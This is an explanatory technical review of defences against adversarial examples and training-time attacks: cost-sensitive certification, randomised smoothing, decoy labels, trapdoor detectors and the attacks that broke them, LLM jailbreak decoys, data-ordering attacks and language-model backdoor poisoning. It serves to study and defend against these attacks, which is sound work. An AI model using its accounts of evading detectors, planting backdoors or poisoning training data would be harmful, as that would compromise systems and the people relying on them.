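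### Training with a certified bound

Zhang and Evans build on an earlier method for proving that no perturbation within a given size limit can change a prediction. A network's final scores are a complicated function of the altered pixels, mainly because each neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The graph of this rule is a bent line, which the method replaces with a triangle that contains it. For example, if a neuron's input can range from −1 to 3, an input of 0 actually produces an output of 0, but the triangle allows any output between 0 and 0.75.

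This change makes the set of possible scores larger but much simpler, and the program can compute a lower bound $J_\varepsilon(x; j \to k)$ on the score of the true class $j$ minus the score of class $k$. If the bound is positive, no allowed perturbation can make the network choose $k$. A negative bound is inconclusive, because the scores that favor $k$ may exist only in the enlarged set.

The training objective, slightly simplified in notation, is

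$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} L(x_i, y_i) + \alpha \sum_j \frac{1}{N_j} \sum_{i:\,y_i=j} \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k \ne j} C_{jk}\, e^{-J_\varepsilon(x_i;\, j \to k)}\Big),$$

where $N_j$ is the number of examples in class $j$. The first term is the usual loss on unaltered images, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second, which penalises low bounds. If an image has only one costly class, at a cost of 1, the logarithm is about 0.05 for a bound of 3 and 1.31 for a bound of −1. Raising the cost to 10 increases the second figure to 3.34. Where the cost is zero, the bound has no effect on training. In the software example, benign programs contribute $\log 1 = 0$.

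The next table compares this method with uniform robust training. The certified error is the share of images in the relevant source classes for which the method couldn't rule out a costly change. The budget was 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 for MNIST and 2 on a scale from 0 to 255 for CIFAR-10.

| Protected against | Certified error, uniform | Certified error, cost-sensitive | Clean error, uniform | Clean error, cost-sensitive |
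|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: any digit → 1 | 2.23% | 0.14% | 3.39% | 3.29% |
| MNIST: any digit → 8 | 5.24% | 0.54% | 3.39% | 3.52% |
| MNIST: 4 → 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% | 3.39% | 3.00% |
| MNIST: even digits → any | 13.13% | 9.44% | 3.39% | 2.82% |
| CIFAR-10: any class → deer | 16.99% | 3.77% | 31.80% | 26.69% |
| CIFAR-10: any class → ship | 9.42% | 3.06% | 31.80% | 24.80% |
| CIFAR-10: animals → vehicles | 16.67% | 7.42% | 31.80% | 26.65% |

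In the first row, the number of vulnerable test images fell from 198 to 12. The improvement shrinks as the matrix includes more class changes, from about 90% for a single pair or target digit to about 30% for half of all possible changes.

The lower clean error on CIFAR-10 suggests that uniform robustness was using up capacity. But the uniform method also lacked the separate clean-image term and the adjustable $\alpha$, so the comparison may overstate the benefit of the cost matrix. The certificate compares the true class only with the classes that the matrix penalizes, so an image can count as protected against "ship" and still be misclassified as a truck.

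Adding costs to ordinary training, without any robust bound, doesn't improve certified robustness. Zhang and Evans tried this on MNIST with costs that grew with the square of the difference between two digits, to model a forger altering a cheque. The average cost of ordinary mistakes fell from 0.054 to 0.016, but the certified cost under attack was 85.197 with or without the weighting. That is the maximum for that cost matrix and test set, so neither network had any certified images. With cost-sensitive robust training, the certified cost was 0.915.

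### Certificates from noise and votes

The triangle bound becomes too expensive for large networks. Randomised smoothing scales better because it treats the network as a black box. The program makes many copies of an input, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can shift only a limited share of the votes. If the true class has a share $p_A$ and the runner-up a share $p_B$, the result can't change for any perturbation shorter than

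$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big[\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big].$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, and $r$, the certified radius, measures the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation rather than the largest change to one pixel.

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, replace the runner-up in the radius formula with the costly class that has the most votes. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the votes for a cat picture are 60% cat, 30% dog, 2% airplane and 8% other classes. The ordinary radius is $0.25 \times (0.25 + 0.52) \approx 0.19$. If only "airplane" is costly, the radius is $0.25 \times (0.25 + 2.05) \approx 0.58$. An attacker who changes the picture by an amount between those two radii may be able to get it classified as a dog, but not as an airplane. The new radius is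 never smaller than the ordinary one, because no costly class can have more votes than the runner-up.

In practice, the program estimates the vote shares from a sample. The usual procedure computes a conservative lower bound on $p_A$ and assumes that all the other votes went to a single rival. Xin and colleagues also count the votes for each costly class, allow for sampling error in each count, and report the larger of the two resulting radii.

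Their training method, Margin-CS, adds a penalty for correctly classified images whose certified radius is below a threshold. Sensitive images have a higher threshold, and the cost matrix weights their penalty. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 cats with a certified radius above 0.5. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over an image, changes each colour value by about 2 out of 255.

| Training | Cat → any class | Cat → bird, deer or dog | Cat → dog | Overall accuracy |
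|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 22.3% | 33.6% | 50.4% | 65.4% |
| Noise, with extra weight on cats | 50.6% | 64.3% | 72.3% | 64.2% |
| SmoothAdv (adversarial training on the votes) | 27.1% | 38.7% | 57.1% | 66.9% |
| SmoothAdv, with extra weight on cats | 53.5% | 75.3% | 80.4% | 66.1% |
| Margin-CS | 54.8% | 80.4% | 92.4% | 67.3–67.5% |

The first row isolates the effect of the certificate, since training with noise alone doesn't use the cost matrix. Certifying only against "dog" instead of against any wrong class more than doubles the certified share. Much of the remaining improvement comes from giving cats more weight, especially in the first column, where Margin-CS is only 1.3 points ahead of the reweighted SmoothAdv.

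Xin and colleagues also compared Margin-CS with Zhang and Evans's method, using a radius of 0.25 and one costly pair. The certified shares were almost the same, at 93.5% and 92.4%, but overall accuracy was 80.9% with Margin-CS and 61.2% with the older method. Margin-CS also runs on ImageNet, which is far too large for the triangle bound.

These CIFAR-10 tests protect a source class or some of its pairs, but none protects a target class against every source. A medical test comes closer because it has only two classes, so protecting one as a source also protects the other as a target. On HAM10k, a set of about 10,000 skin lesion images, Xin and colleagues weighted the error of calling a malignant lesion benign ten times as heavily as the reverse. Certified robustness was 34.4%, compared with 21.7% for the best alternative. But even without an attack, the network recognised only 41.3% of malignant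 lesions.

For two-class problems, *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (2023) offers a certificate that needs no sampling. In its simplest form, the network computes a convex score $g(x)$, which is positive for the sensitive class, such as malware. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so

$$g(x+\delta) \ge g(x) + \nabla g(x) \cdot \delta.$$

The score therefore stays positive for every perturbation shorter than $g(x)/\|\nabla g(x)\|$, so a program flagged as malware stays flagged. The guarantee does not cover benign programs.

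### Costs without certificates

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Learning with Cost-Sensitive Classes*, add costs to ordinary adversarial training. Their cost-sensitive adversarial model, which they first submitted in 2021, minimises

$$L(x_{adv}, y) + \sum_k C_{yk}\, p_k(x_{adv}),$$

where $x_{adv}$ is an adversarial example. The second term is the expected cost of the network's prediction. To protect a class $p$, they set the cost to 10 for every error into or out of that class and 1 for every other error, which fills both its row and its column.

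Shen and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the ten protected classes. Under projected gradient descent, accuracy on the protected class averaged about 80% on MNIST, compared with 47% for an undefended network. On CIFAR-10, it averaged 46%, compared with 16% for the undefended network. This comparison is weak evidence for the cost matrix, because the undefended network had no adversarial training. An undefended network usually has almost no robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the stated budget of 8, so the 16% figure also suggests that the attack was weak. Under CW, a stronger attack, accuracy was 0% for every model and protected class on CIFAR-10. They concluded that their training had partly hidden the gradients that attackers use, rather than making the network robust. On CIFAR-100, they tested three protected classes with a deeper network, and accuracy under projected gradient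 descent was at most 2.41%.

Accuracy on images of class $p$ shows how well a network keeps those images in the class, but not whether an attacker can push other images into it. A network that predicts $p$ too readily has high accuracy on images of $p$ but is vulnerable to attacks that target $p$.

### What the other classes lose

When the defender protects a target column, a network can take the opposite shortcut and never predict the target class. If that class is "ship", the network is perfectly robust against attackers who want that answer but useless for recognising ships. The clean-image term discourages this, and the low overall error in Zhang and Evans' tests shows that their networks didn't stop predicting the target class altogether. Accuracy on that class can still drop by a smaller amount without raising overall error much.

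The 92.4% for cats in the Margin-CS test is similarly open to question, because the network may have been labelling too many other animals as cats, which would make "cat" an easier target. Xin and colleagues define the radius of a misclassified image as zero, so the network must have recognised at least 92.4% of the cats. Its overall accuracy was 67.3%, so the other nine classes averaged at most 64.5%.

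When Xin and colleagues raised the weights on the robustness terms from 1 to 6, the certified share of sensitive images rose from 22% to 81%, but overall accuracy fell from 69% to 58%. They chose a weight of 3, which gave a certified share of 51% and an overall accuracy of 67%.

This loss may be larger for similar classes. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) adjusted the robustness of the cat class in CIFAR-10 by changing only the weight on the dog class, and found similar links between automobiles and trucks and between airplanes and ships. Protecting one class could therefore make the class most similar to it less robust, with little change in the average. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) has the opposite goal of making robustness more even across classes.

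### Who sets the costs, and what if they are wrong?

Someone has to choose the numbers in the matrix. Zhang and Evans acknowledge that MNIST and CIFAR-10 have no obvious security costs, so they made up representative tasks. They also point out that the costs of accidental errors and attacks can differ. For example, blocking a harmless program annoys its user, but an attacker may gain nothing from it.

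*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) derives a cost for each example from disagreement between the people who labelled it. This is a sensible way to judge ordinary mistakes, since confusing two classes that people also confuse is more forgivable. But it is a poor measure of what an attacker stands to gain, because a forger may profit most from an error that no person would make.

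*Adversaries With Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2025) proposes "strategic training", which defends a network against a set of attackers with different possible goals. If the set includes every possible goal, this is equivalent to ordinary adversarial training. A narrower set can give better results against the expected attackers, but it leaves the network less robust against an attacker whose goals aren't limited to that set.

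The same risk applies to every zero in a cost matrix. If the defender protects only the pair "stop sign → speed limit", an attacker can start from a yield sign instead. Filling the whole speed-limit column prevents this, but the attacker can still switch to another target class. The small differences that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured suggest that such a switch often takes little extra distortion.

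Giving less serious errors a small non-zero cost is a partial safeguard. In one CIFAR-10 test, Zhang and Evans assigned a cost to every misclassification of a vehicle, but made misclassifying it as an animal ten times as costly as misclassifying it as another vehicle. The average certified cost fell by about a quarter, from 4.183 to 3.095. This reduction was much smaller than those for a single target class, where training only had to prevent misclassification into that class.

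## Adding labels or triggers that redirect an attacker's search

Cost-sensitive training makes certain errors harder to reach, while another approach leaves errors reachable and tries to control which one the attacker finds. Attackers find adversarial examples by a gradient search over the pixels, so the defender can train the network to have an easy solution near every image, which the search will probably reach first. The defender can then either convert this planted solution back to the right answer or recognise it by the activations it produces in the network.

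Target Training adds labels, and trapdoors add triggers. Both had excellent results in their original tests. Later attacks broke trapdoors and a close relative of Target Training, in each case by using a search objective that better matched the attacker's goal.

### A second label for every example

Many attacks look for the smallest change that produces an error. Lindqvist (2020), in *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail*, starts from the usual formula for such a search:

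$$\min_\delta \; c\,\|\delta\|^2 + L(x+\delta,\, l).$$

Here $l$ is a wrong label and $c$ sets how much a small change matters. The ideal solution would be the image itself, with $\delta = 0$, if the network already gave a high probability to some other label. Target Training creates that situation by teaching the network two labels for every image. With $k$ classes numbered from 0, it works as follows:

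1. The trainer gives the network $2k$ outputs instead of $k$.
2. The program duplicates each image in a batch. The original keeps its label $i$, and the identical copy gets the label $i+k$.
3. The network trains on the doubled batch with the ordinary cross-entropy loss.
4. At test time, the classifier adds each pair of output probabilities, $y_i = s_i + s_{i+k}$, and predicts the class with the largest sum.

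Each image appears in training equally often with each of its two labels, so the network's average loss on the image is $-\tfrac12 \log s_i - \tfrac12 \log s_{i+k}$. The loss is lowest when both probabilities are 0.5.

Suppose there are two classes, cat (0) and dog (1). Output 2 is a second label for cats, and output 3 is a second label for dogs. The table shows made-up probabilities for one picture of a cat.

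| Picture | $s_0$ | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ | Cat, $s_0+s_2$ | Dog, $s_1+s_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| After a search for any label but 0 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| After a search for label 1 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

In the second row, a tiny change makes label 2 the most probable, so the attacker's program reports success and stops. The classifier adds the pair's probabilities and still outputs "cat". Lindqvist measured the same effect on MNIST. For one picture of a 3, the two correct labels had probabilities of 0.776 and 0.224 before the attack and 0.492 and 0.508 after it.

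In the third row, the attacker wants a particular class. Label 2 doesn't help the attacker reach that class, so the search doesn't move toward it. Lindqvist's 2020 paper excludes targeted attacks from its threat model and lists them among the attacks that could defeat the method. So despite its name, Target Training offers little protection against targeted attacks, such as an attempt to have every input classified as "dog".

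### Results against small and large perturbations

Lindqvist (2021) reports in *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* that Target Training had 84.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, set to look for the smallest change to the image. An undefended network had 8.5% accuracy under the same attack and 84.3% on unaltered images. Target Training's accuracy was 86.6% under DeepFool, another attack that minimises the change, and 86.7% on unaltered images. Target Training doesn't need adversarial examples to defend against these attacks, so it avoids the step that takes the most computation in adversarial training.

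Duplicates are not enough against attacks that don't minimise the change to the input. Projected gradient descent, for example, uses whatever perturbation budget it has and can move well past the planted solution. The CW attack does something similar when the attacker raises its confidence setting, which makes it search for a more confident misclassification. Against these attacks, Target Training replaces each duplicate with an adversarial example labelled $i+k$. The trainer has to guess the attack in advance, and clean accuracy drops to between 76% and 78%.

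In the high-confidence CW test, this version was 76.4% accurate, compared with 69.1% for ordinary adversarial training. Lindqvist proposes using $3k$ outputs to cover both kinds of attack at once, with one extra set for duplicates and one for adversarial examples.

### What happens when the attacker uses the sum

Lindqvist also ran what the 2021 paper calls an adaptive attack, which leaves out the final addition and works on the network's 20 separate outputs. This is the easier case for the defence, because the extra labels can distract a search only if the search treats them as wrong answers. The main tests were supposed to attack the complete classifier, including the sum. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10:

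| Attack | Complete classifier | Without the sum |
|---|---|---|
| CW, smallest overall change | 84.8% | 84.7% |
| DeepFool | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| CW, high confidence | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Fast gradient sign (a single step) | 72.0% | 72.1% |
| CW, smallest change to any pixel | 21.3% | 84.2% |
| Projected gradient descent | 7.1% | 76.3% |

The last two rows show that most of the protection disappears when the search uses the sum, because moving probability from label $i$ to label $i+k$ no longer counts as progress. Lindqvist attributes the 7.1% accuracy to the network's small size, but networks of the same size reached 76.3% when the attack didn't use the sum, so size can't explain the difference.

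The choice of software may explain why the first three rows did not change. Lindqvist generated those attacks with one library, CleverHans, and the other three with a different one. CleverHans may have read the 20 outputs directly in both tests. If so, the 84.8% only shows that a search aimed at the decoys finds them. Another hint is that, in the 2020 paper, giving the CW attack 100,000 steps instead of 1,000 raised the defended network's accuracy from 85.6% to 86.2%. Lindqvist takes this as a sign that the trick works, but a search for real errors shouldn't do worse with more steps.

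Some of the attacks were also weak. Projected gradient descent with a budget of 0.3 left an undefended MNIST network at 90.7% accuracy, although it normally reduces such networks to nearly zero. On CIFAR-10, it left the adversarially trained baseline at 76.2%, but adversarial examples made on an undefended network reduced that baseline to 10.0%. A direct attack on a network should lower its accuracy at least as much as examples transferred from another network. Target Training's accuracy on the transferred examples was 10.8%.

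The targeted attacks look even less reliable. A targeted CW attack lowered the undefended network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.3 percentage points. Lindqvist concluded that targeted attacks are much weaker than untargeted ones, but it is more likely that this particular attack hardly ever worked.

All the networks were small, with six convolutional layers for CIFAR-10 and two for MNIST. Lindqvist chose them to show that the method doesn't need a large network, but the experiments don't show how it performs on the larger ones in common use.

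### A close relative under a better attack

These figures are all Lindqvist's own, and there may be no independent test of Target Training. The nearest thing to one is work by Wang, Liu and colleagues on a similar defence, DUCAT, in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024). They noticed that four forms of adversarial training mostly fail on the same images, and suspected that forcing an image and its adversarial version into one class is too demanding for a network. Like Target Training, DUCAT has two outputs per class and maps the second back to the first at test time. Unlike Target Training, it uses soft labels, so a clean image belongs mainly to label $i$ and partly to $i+k$, and an adversarial image mainly to $i+k$ and partly to $i$.

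Before settling on soft labels, Wang and colleagues tried hard labels, with clean images labelled $i$ and adversarial images labelled $i+k$, as in the version of Target Training that uses adversarial examples. Robust accuracy was very high under the attack used in training but collapsed under AutoAttack.

The soft-label version did well under AutoAttack. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested it with an attack that lowers the scores of both labels of the true class, and it did worse. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, for three kinds of adversarial training.

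| Adversarial training | One label per class, AutoAttack | DUCAT, AutoAttack | DUCAT, attack on both labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.74% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| MART | 46.70% | 50.18% | 39.83% |
| Consistency | 47.72% | 57.18% | 31.32% |

Against the standard version, the new attack typically beat AutoAttack's result within three steps, while AutoAttack takes 4,900. The second label had been diverting AutoAttack's search. The extra label also seems to have made the networks less robust, since every figure in the last column is lower than the one for adversarial training without extra labels. DUCAT raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 88.81% with standard adversarial training, so it shifts the balance from robust accuracy towards clean accuracy.

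DUCAT trains its networks on attacked images, which may give them some resistance to an attack that ignores the decoys. Target Training without adversarial examples adds only duplicated images, so there is no particular reason to expect its networks to resist such an attack.

### Trapdoors

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, steer the attacker's search to a solution the defender can recognise, rather than to a harmless one. For each class $t$ they want to protect, they train their own backdoor, called a trapdoor, into the network. Its trigger $\Delta_t$ is a faint pattern that makes the network classify any image as $t$. An attacker who searches for a small change leading to $t$ will tend to rediscover the trapdoor, since it is the shortest way there. The defender never adds this trigger to incoming images, whereas defensive triggers that override an attacker's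 backdoor are added to them.

The training objective for one protected class is

$$\min_\theta \; L(x, y) + \lambda\, L(x + \Delta_t,\, t),$$

averaged over images from other classes. To protect every class, the trainer adds one such term for each. The trigger for a single class was a square of 6 × 6 pixels, blended in at 10% opacity. For all classes together, each trigger consisted of five smaller squares of random noise scattered over the image.

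After training, the defender runs many images with the trigger through the network and averages the activations just before the final step. This average is the trapdoor's signature, $S_t$. When the deployed network classifies an input $x$ as $t$, the detector compares the input's activations $g(x)$ with the signature and flags the input if

$$\cos\big(g(x), S_t\big) > \phi_t.$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists of activations are proportional. For example, with two activations, a signature of (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of 0.999 with an attacked frog at (1.5, 2.2) and 0.78 with a real airplane at (2.0, 0.5). A threshold of 0.9 separates the two images. In practice, the defender sets the threshold so that the detector wrongly flags a chosen share of clean images.

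Shan and colleagues tested six targeted attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The table gives the lowest and highest detection rates across the six.

| Dataset | Classes | One class protected | All classes protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 95.0–100% | 94.1–100% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 93.8–100% | 95.6–98.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 96.4–100% | 94.0–100% |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 96.8–100% | 94.8–100% |

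Protecting all classes with trapdoors lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.04 percentage points and lengthened training by at most half. False alarms could be a bigger problem. If ten of 10,000 inputs are attacks, a detector with a 5% false alarm rate would raise about 500 false alarms while catching nine or ten attacks. At a 2% false alarm rate, the detector still caught at least 88.3% of attacks when all classes had trapdoors.

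An attacker can try to avoid the trapdoors by searching for adversarial examples on a network without them, then using those examples on the protected network. At most 3% of the examples worked, even when the attacker had the original network from before the trapdoors were added, so the attacker had to work with the protected network directly.

Shan and colleagues also prove that an input whose features closely resemble the trapdoor's will very probably be classified as $t$. They acknowledge that the proof does not rule out adversarial examples that are classified as $t$ without resembling the trapdoor.

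### The partial break and the reply

Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, found inputs within the original perturbation budget that the network misclassifies and that don't resemble the trapdoor. The baseline detector caught 0% of them at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

The detector's AUC fell below 0.02. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random attacked input as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. At 0.02, the detector nearly always scored attacked inputs as less suspicious than clean ones. Keeping the signature secret didn't prevent the attack, because an attacker can estimate it from the adversarial examples the network produces. Breaking the defence took two and a half hours from first opening the code.

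Carlini had shared this work with Shan and colleagues, who included two such attacks in the final version of their paper and agreed that both effectively break the basic design. They proposed having the detector compare only a random sample of neurons, which the defender can redraw at any time, and giving each class several trapdoors. On MNIST, the attack in which the attacker knows the signature succeeded nearly 90% of the time against the basic detector and about 40% of the time when the detector used 5% of the neurons. Extra trapdoors made little difference to that attack. Shan and colleagues called these results preliminary and wrote that trapdoors "do have significant vulnerabilities".

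Carlini's note did not test the amended design, so the break was only partial. A year later, Bryniarski, Hingun, Carlini and colleagues tested a version with randomly sampled neurons on CIFAR-10 in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021). They picked a wrong class at random as the target for each image. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, 100% of attacks reached their target class undetected, compared with the 2% reported in the original paper. Even when the detector rejected half of all clean images, 92% of attacks succeeded at a budget of 8. Shan and colleagues confirmed that the examples evaded their detector.

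### A corrected label or an alarm

If Target Training worked as intended, it would give the defender the right answer but no sign of an attack. That suits a car approaching a stop sign, which can't wait for someone to investigate. The defender can't tell an attacked image from a clean one by checking which of the paired labels ranks higher, because clean images are already split almost evenly between the two. In Lindqvist's MNIST examples, the network ranked the second label higher for an unaltered 1 and an unaltered 9.

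When an input matches a trapdoor's signature, the defender learns which class the attacker was targeting, but not what the image really shows. That is enough for a face-recognition lock, which can stay shut and call a guard. The defender can then block the sender or replace the trapdoors. Trapdoors also let a defender protect only the classes that matter, such as the few employees who can open a vault. In DUCAT, a prediction of the second label both warns of an attack and can be mapped back to the original class.

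The two defenses also fail differently. An attack that gets past Target Training gives the defender a wrong label with nothing to mark it as suspicious. If an attack gets past a trapdoor detector, the defender has only the underlying network, which was not designed to resist attacks. Without the detector, nearly all the attacks on that network succeeded more than 90% of the time, about as often as on an ordinary network.

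### Decoy answers in language models

A recent defence for language models plants a different kind of solution for the attacker's search to find. Attackers often use a program that rewrites a forbidden request many times and a second model, the judge, that scores each reply for harmfulness. *Training with Honeypots* (Simko, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) points out that judges often give high scores to useless replies. In one example, the reply to a request for malware is an instruction to tap the Ctrl key three times.

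They train the model to make both real harmful replies and such decoys unlikely, but the decoys less so. For a request $x$ with a decoy $y_d$ and a harmful reply $y_h$, the extra loss is

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[s(x, y_d) - s(x, y_h) - m\big]\Big),$$

where $s$ is the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ and $m$ set the strength and the margin. With $\beta = 1$ and $m = 0$, a decoy scoring −2 against a harmful reply at −1 gives a loss of 1.31. Swapping the scores lowers it to 0.31.

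This decoy is a fallback for when the model's refusals fail, whereas a trapdoor is meant to attract every attack. Simko and colleagues report that the training made successful attacks less useful and, in most settings, less frequent. The defense still depends on the attacker's judge mistaking a decoy for a genuine response. Simko and colleagues expect attackers to respond with stronger judges or human reviewers, which would make large-scale misuse more expensive but not impossible.

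## The order in which training data is presented

The defences so far change the examples, their labels or the loss, but a trainer also decides the order in which the network sees the examples. Most developers leave this to their software, which usually shuffles the examples randomly for every epoch. An attacker who controls that software can do harm without altering any examples, so the shuffle needs protection. A trainer could also choose the order deliberately, for example by putting the most trusted data last in the hope that it overwrites anything the network learned from poison.

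### Why order changes the result

Take two batches, A and B. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be their gradients at the starting weights $\theta_0$, and let $H_A$ and $H_B$ be their Hessians, the matrices that describe how each gradient changes as the weights move. After a step on A, the weights are $\theta_0 - \eta g_A$, and the gradient of B has become roughly $g_B - \eta H_B g_A$. The two possible orders therefore give

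$$\text{A then B:}\quad \theta \approx \theta_0 - \eta(g_A + g_B) + \eta^2 H_B\, g_A,$$

$$\text{B then A:}\quad \theta \approx \theta_0 - \eta(g_A + g_B) + \eta^2 H_A\, g_B.$$

The first-order terms are identical, and the results differ by $\eta^2(H_B g_A - H_A g_B)$.

Suppose a network has a single weight, which starts at 0. Batch A has the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$ and pulls the weight towards 1, while batch B has the loss $\tfrac12(\theta+1)^2$ and pulls it towards −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, training on A and then B moves the weight to 0.1 and then to −0.01. Training on B and then A ends at +0.01, so the later batch has slightly more influence in both cases.

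The order of any two steps makes only a tiny difference, but an epoch of 391 steps contains about 76,000 pairs. These differences tend to cancel when the order is shuffled randomly, while someone who chooses the order can make them add up.

Order also determines which examples share a batch, which can matter more. On average, the gradient of a random batch equals the gradient of the whole training set, but a batch that contains only airplanes pushes the network toward classifying every input as an airplane.

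### Attacks that use only clean data

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, assumed that an attacker controls some component between the stored data and the network, such as the disk, the operating system or the code that draws the batches. With a normal shuffle, their network reached 90.51% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Reordering whole batches lowered this to 78–80%. Regrouping the images into different batches kept accuracy close to random guessing in almost every epoch after the attack began. On a set of news articles, reordering batches changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, while regrouping the articles lowered it by 2 to 34 points.

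A short attack can have a lasting effect. When Shumailov and colleagues rearranged the batches in the tenth epoch only, accuracy was still three points lower at epoch 100. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) found a milder effect from starting training with a short, adversarially chosen sequence of unaltered examples. Accuracy was modestly lower, but the model continued to learn.

An attacker can even plant a backdoor with clean images. A training step uses only the combined gradient of a batch, so the attacker can look for clean images whose combined gradient resembles that of a poisoned batch. Shumailov and colleagues tested this with a flag-like trigger that affected 30% of the image. An attacker with access to the model got 91% of triggered test images classified into the target class, compared with over 99% for ordinary poisoning. Without access to the model, the best result was 68%. These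 figures include real members of the target class, so a model with no backdoor would score about 10%. The results varied widely between target classes, and with a trigger made of nine white lines, the rate never exceeded 34%.

To create this backdoor, the attacker inserted extra batches of selected images in addition to changing the order. Counting how often each image appears could expose this, but it wouldn't reveal the rearranging and regrouping attacks, which can use every image exactly once per epoch.

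### A shuffle that others can check

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers should be able to show where the randomness behind their batches came from. One way is to generate the shuffle from a seed, a number that fixes the output of a random-number generator. Anyone with the seed and the dataset can regenerate the order and compare it with a log of what the network received.

A dishonest trainer could try many random seeds and keep one that puts the data in a useful order. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposes computing the seed from the dataset itself, so that changing one bit of the data produces a completely different order. The dataset must be large enough that nobody can find a particular order by brute force. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses publicly verifiable randomness that the trainer can't manipulate. With 50,000 examples and batches of 128, the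 trainer then has only 391 batches available per epoch, instead of every possible combination of examples.

The checker also needs to know that the trainer used those batches. In *SEDULity* (2025), the starting weights and the seeded shuffle determine the weights at the end of an epoch, so a checker can repeat the epoch and compare the results. Two processors may round numbers differently, so *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) combines shared randomness for the batches with a log of rounding information. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) replaces the second run with cryptography. The trainer publishes hashes that commit to the data and the weights, commits to an order, and proves batch by batch that the training followed that order, without revealing the data.

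These measures do not make poisoned data safe. *Trustless Audits* explicitly excludes data poisoning from its guarantees, since a trainer can follow a verified order on a poisoned dataset. Still, for a developer who trains on their own machines, deriving the seed from the data and logging the order should add very little overhead.

### Comparing runs from several providers

A customer who rents training from a cloud provider may be unable to check how the provider shuffles the training data. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) propose that the customer compare results from several providers. One provider trains the model in short sub-runs, and other providers repeat a random selection of them from the same starting weights.

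Honest providers return slightly different models because of random shuffling, random image alterations and hardware differences. The customer measures how differently each pair of models responds to partly masked inputs, and looks for the group of distances with the smallest variance. The customer then uses a statistical test to check whether a given provider's distances fit that group.

In the main experiments, eight of 16 servers planted backdoors, each with a different attack or trigger. Across 15 variations of the set-up, the method classified 239 of 240 servers correctly. Its one error was to classify an honest server as malicious.

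This protection requires extra training. If an attacker needs only one step to plant a backdoor, the chance of checking the sub-run that contains it is $mk/T$, where $m$ is the number of sub-runs checked, $k$ is the number of steps in each, and $T$ is the total number of steps. Checking nine of 45 sub-runs gives a 20% chance. The standard test needs about six honest servers, and with eight servers in total these checks would add 140% to the computation needed for training. Jia and colleagues expect that a real attacker would have to reinforce the backdoor repeatedly, making detection more likely.

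The method assumes that malicious providers don't collude or plant the same backdoor. Jia and colleagues argue that a backdoor planted through data order would also stand out, because its updates differ from those of random batches. However, none of the eight attacks in their main experiments planted a backdoor this way. If the customer's own data contains poison, honest providers will all train models with the same backdoor, and those models will agree.

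### Poison first, last or spread evenly

A trainer who trusts some sources more than others could put the doubtful data first and the trusted data last. The most direct evidence on this comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which studies language models that generate text.

The main experiment in "Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" presented the training data in random order. Models with 600 million to 13 billion weights were trained from scratch, with proportionally more text for the larger models. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, while 100 were not. Those 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, but training on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model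 gave it no extra protection.

They tested the effect of training order by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with eight billion weights, on 1,000 or 10,000 examples. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The table shows the results of moving the poisoned examples to different points in the order.

| Position of the poison | Constant learning rate | Steadily falling learning rate |
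|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | Most effective | Most effective |
| First | Mostly ineffective | Mostly ineffective |
| Last | Effective with 100 or more examples | Ineffective |

When the model was fine-tuned on poisoned data first, continued fine-tuning on clean data eventually removed the backdoor. After 100,000 clean examples, the attack success rate was close to zero regardless of how many poisoned examples the model was fine-tuned on.

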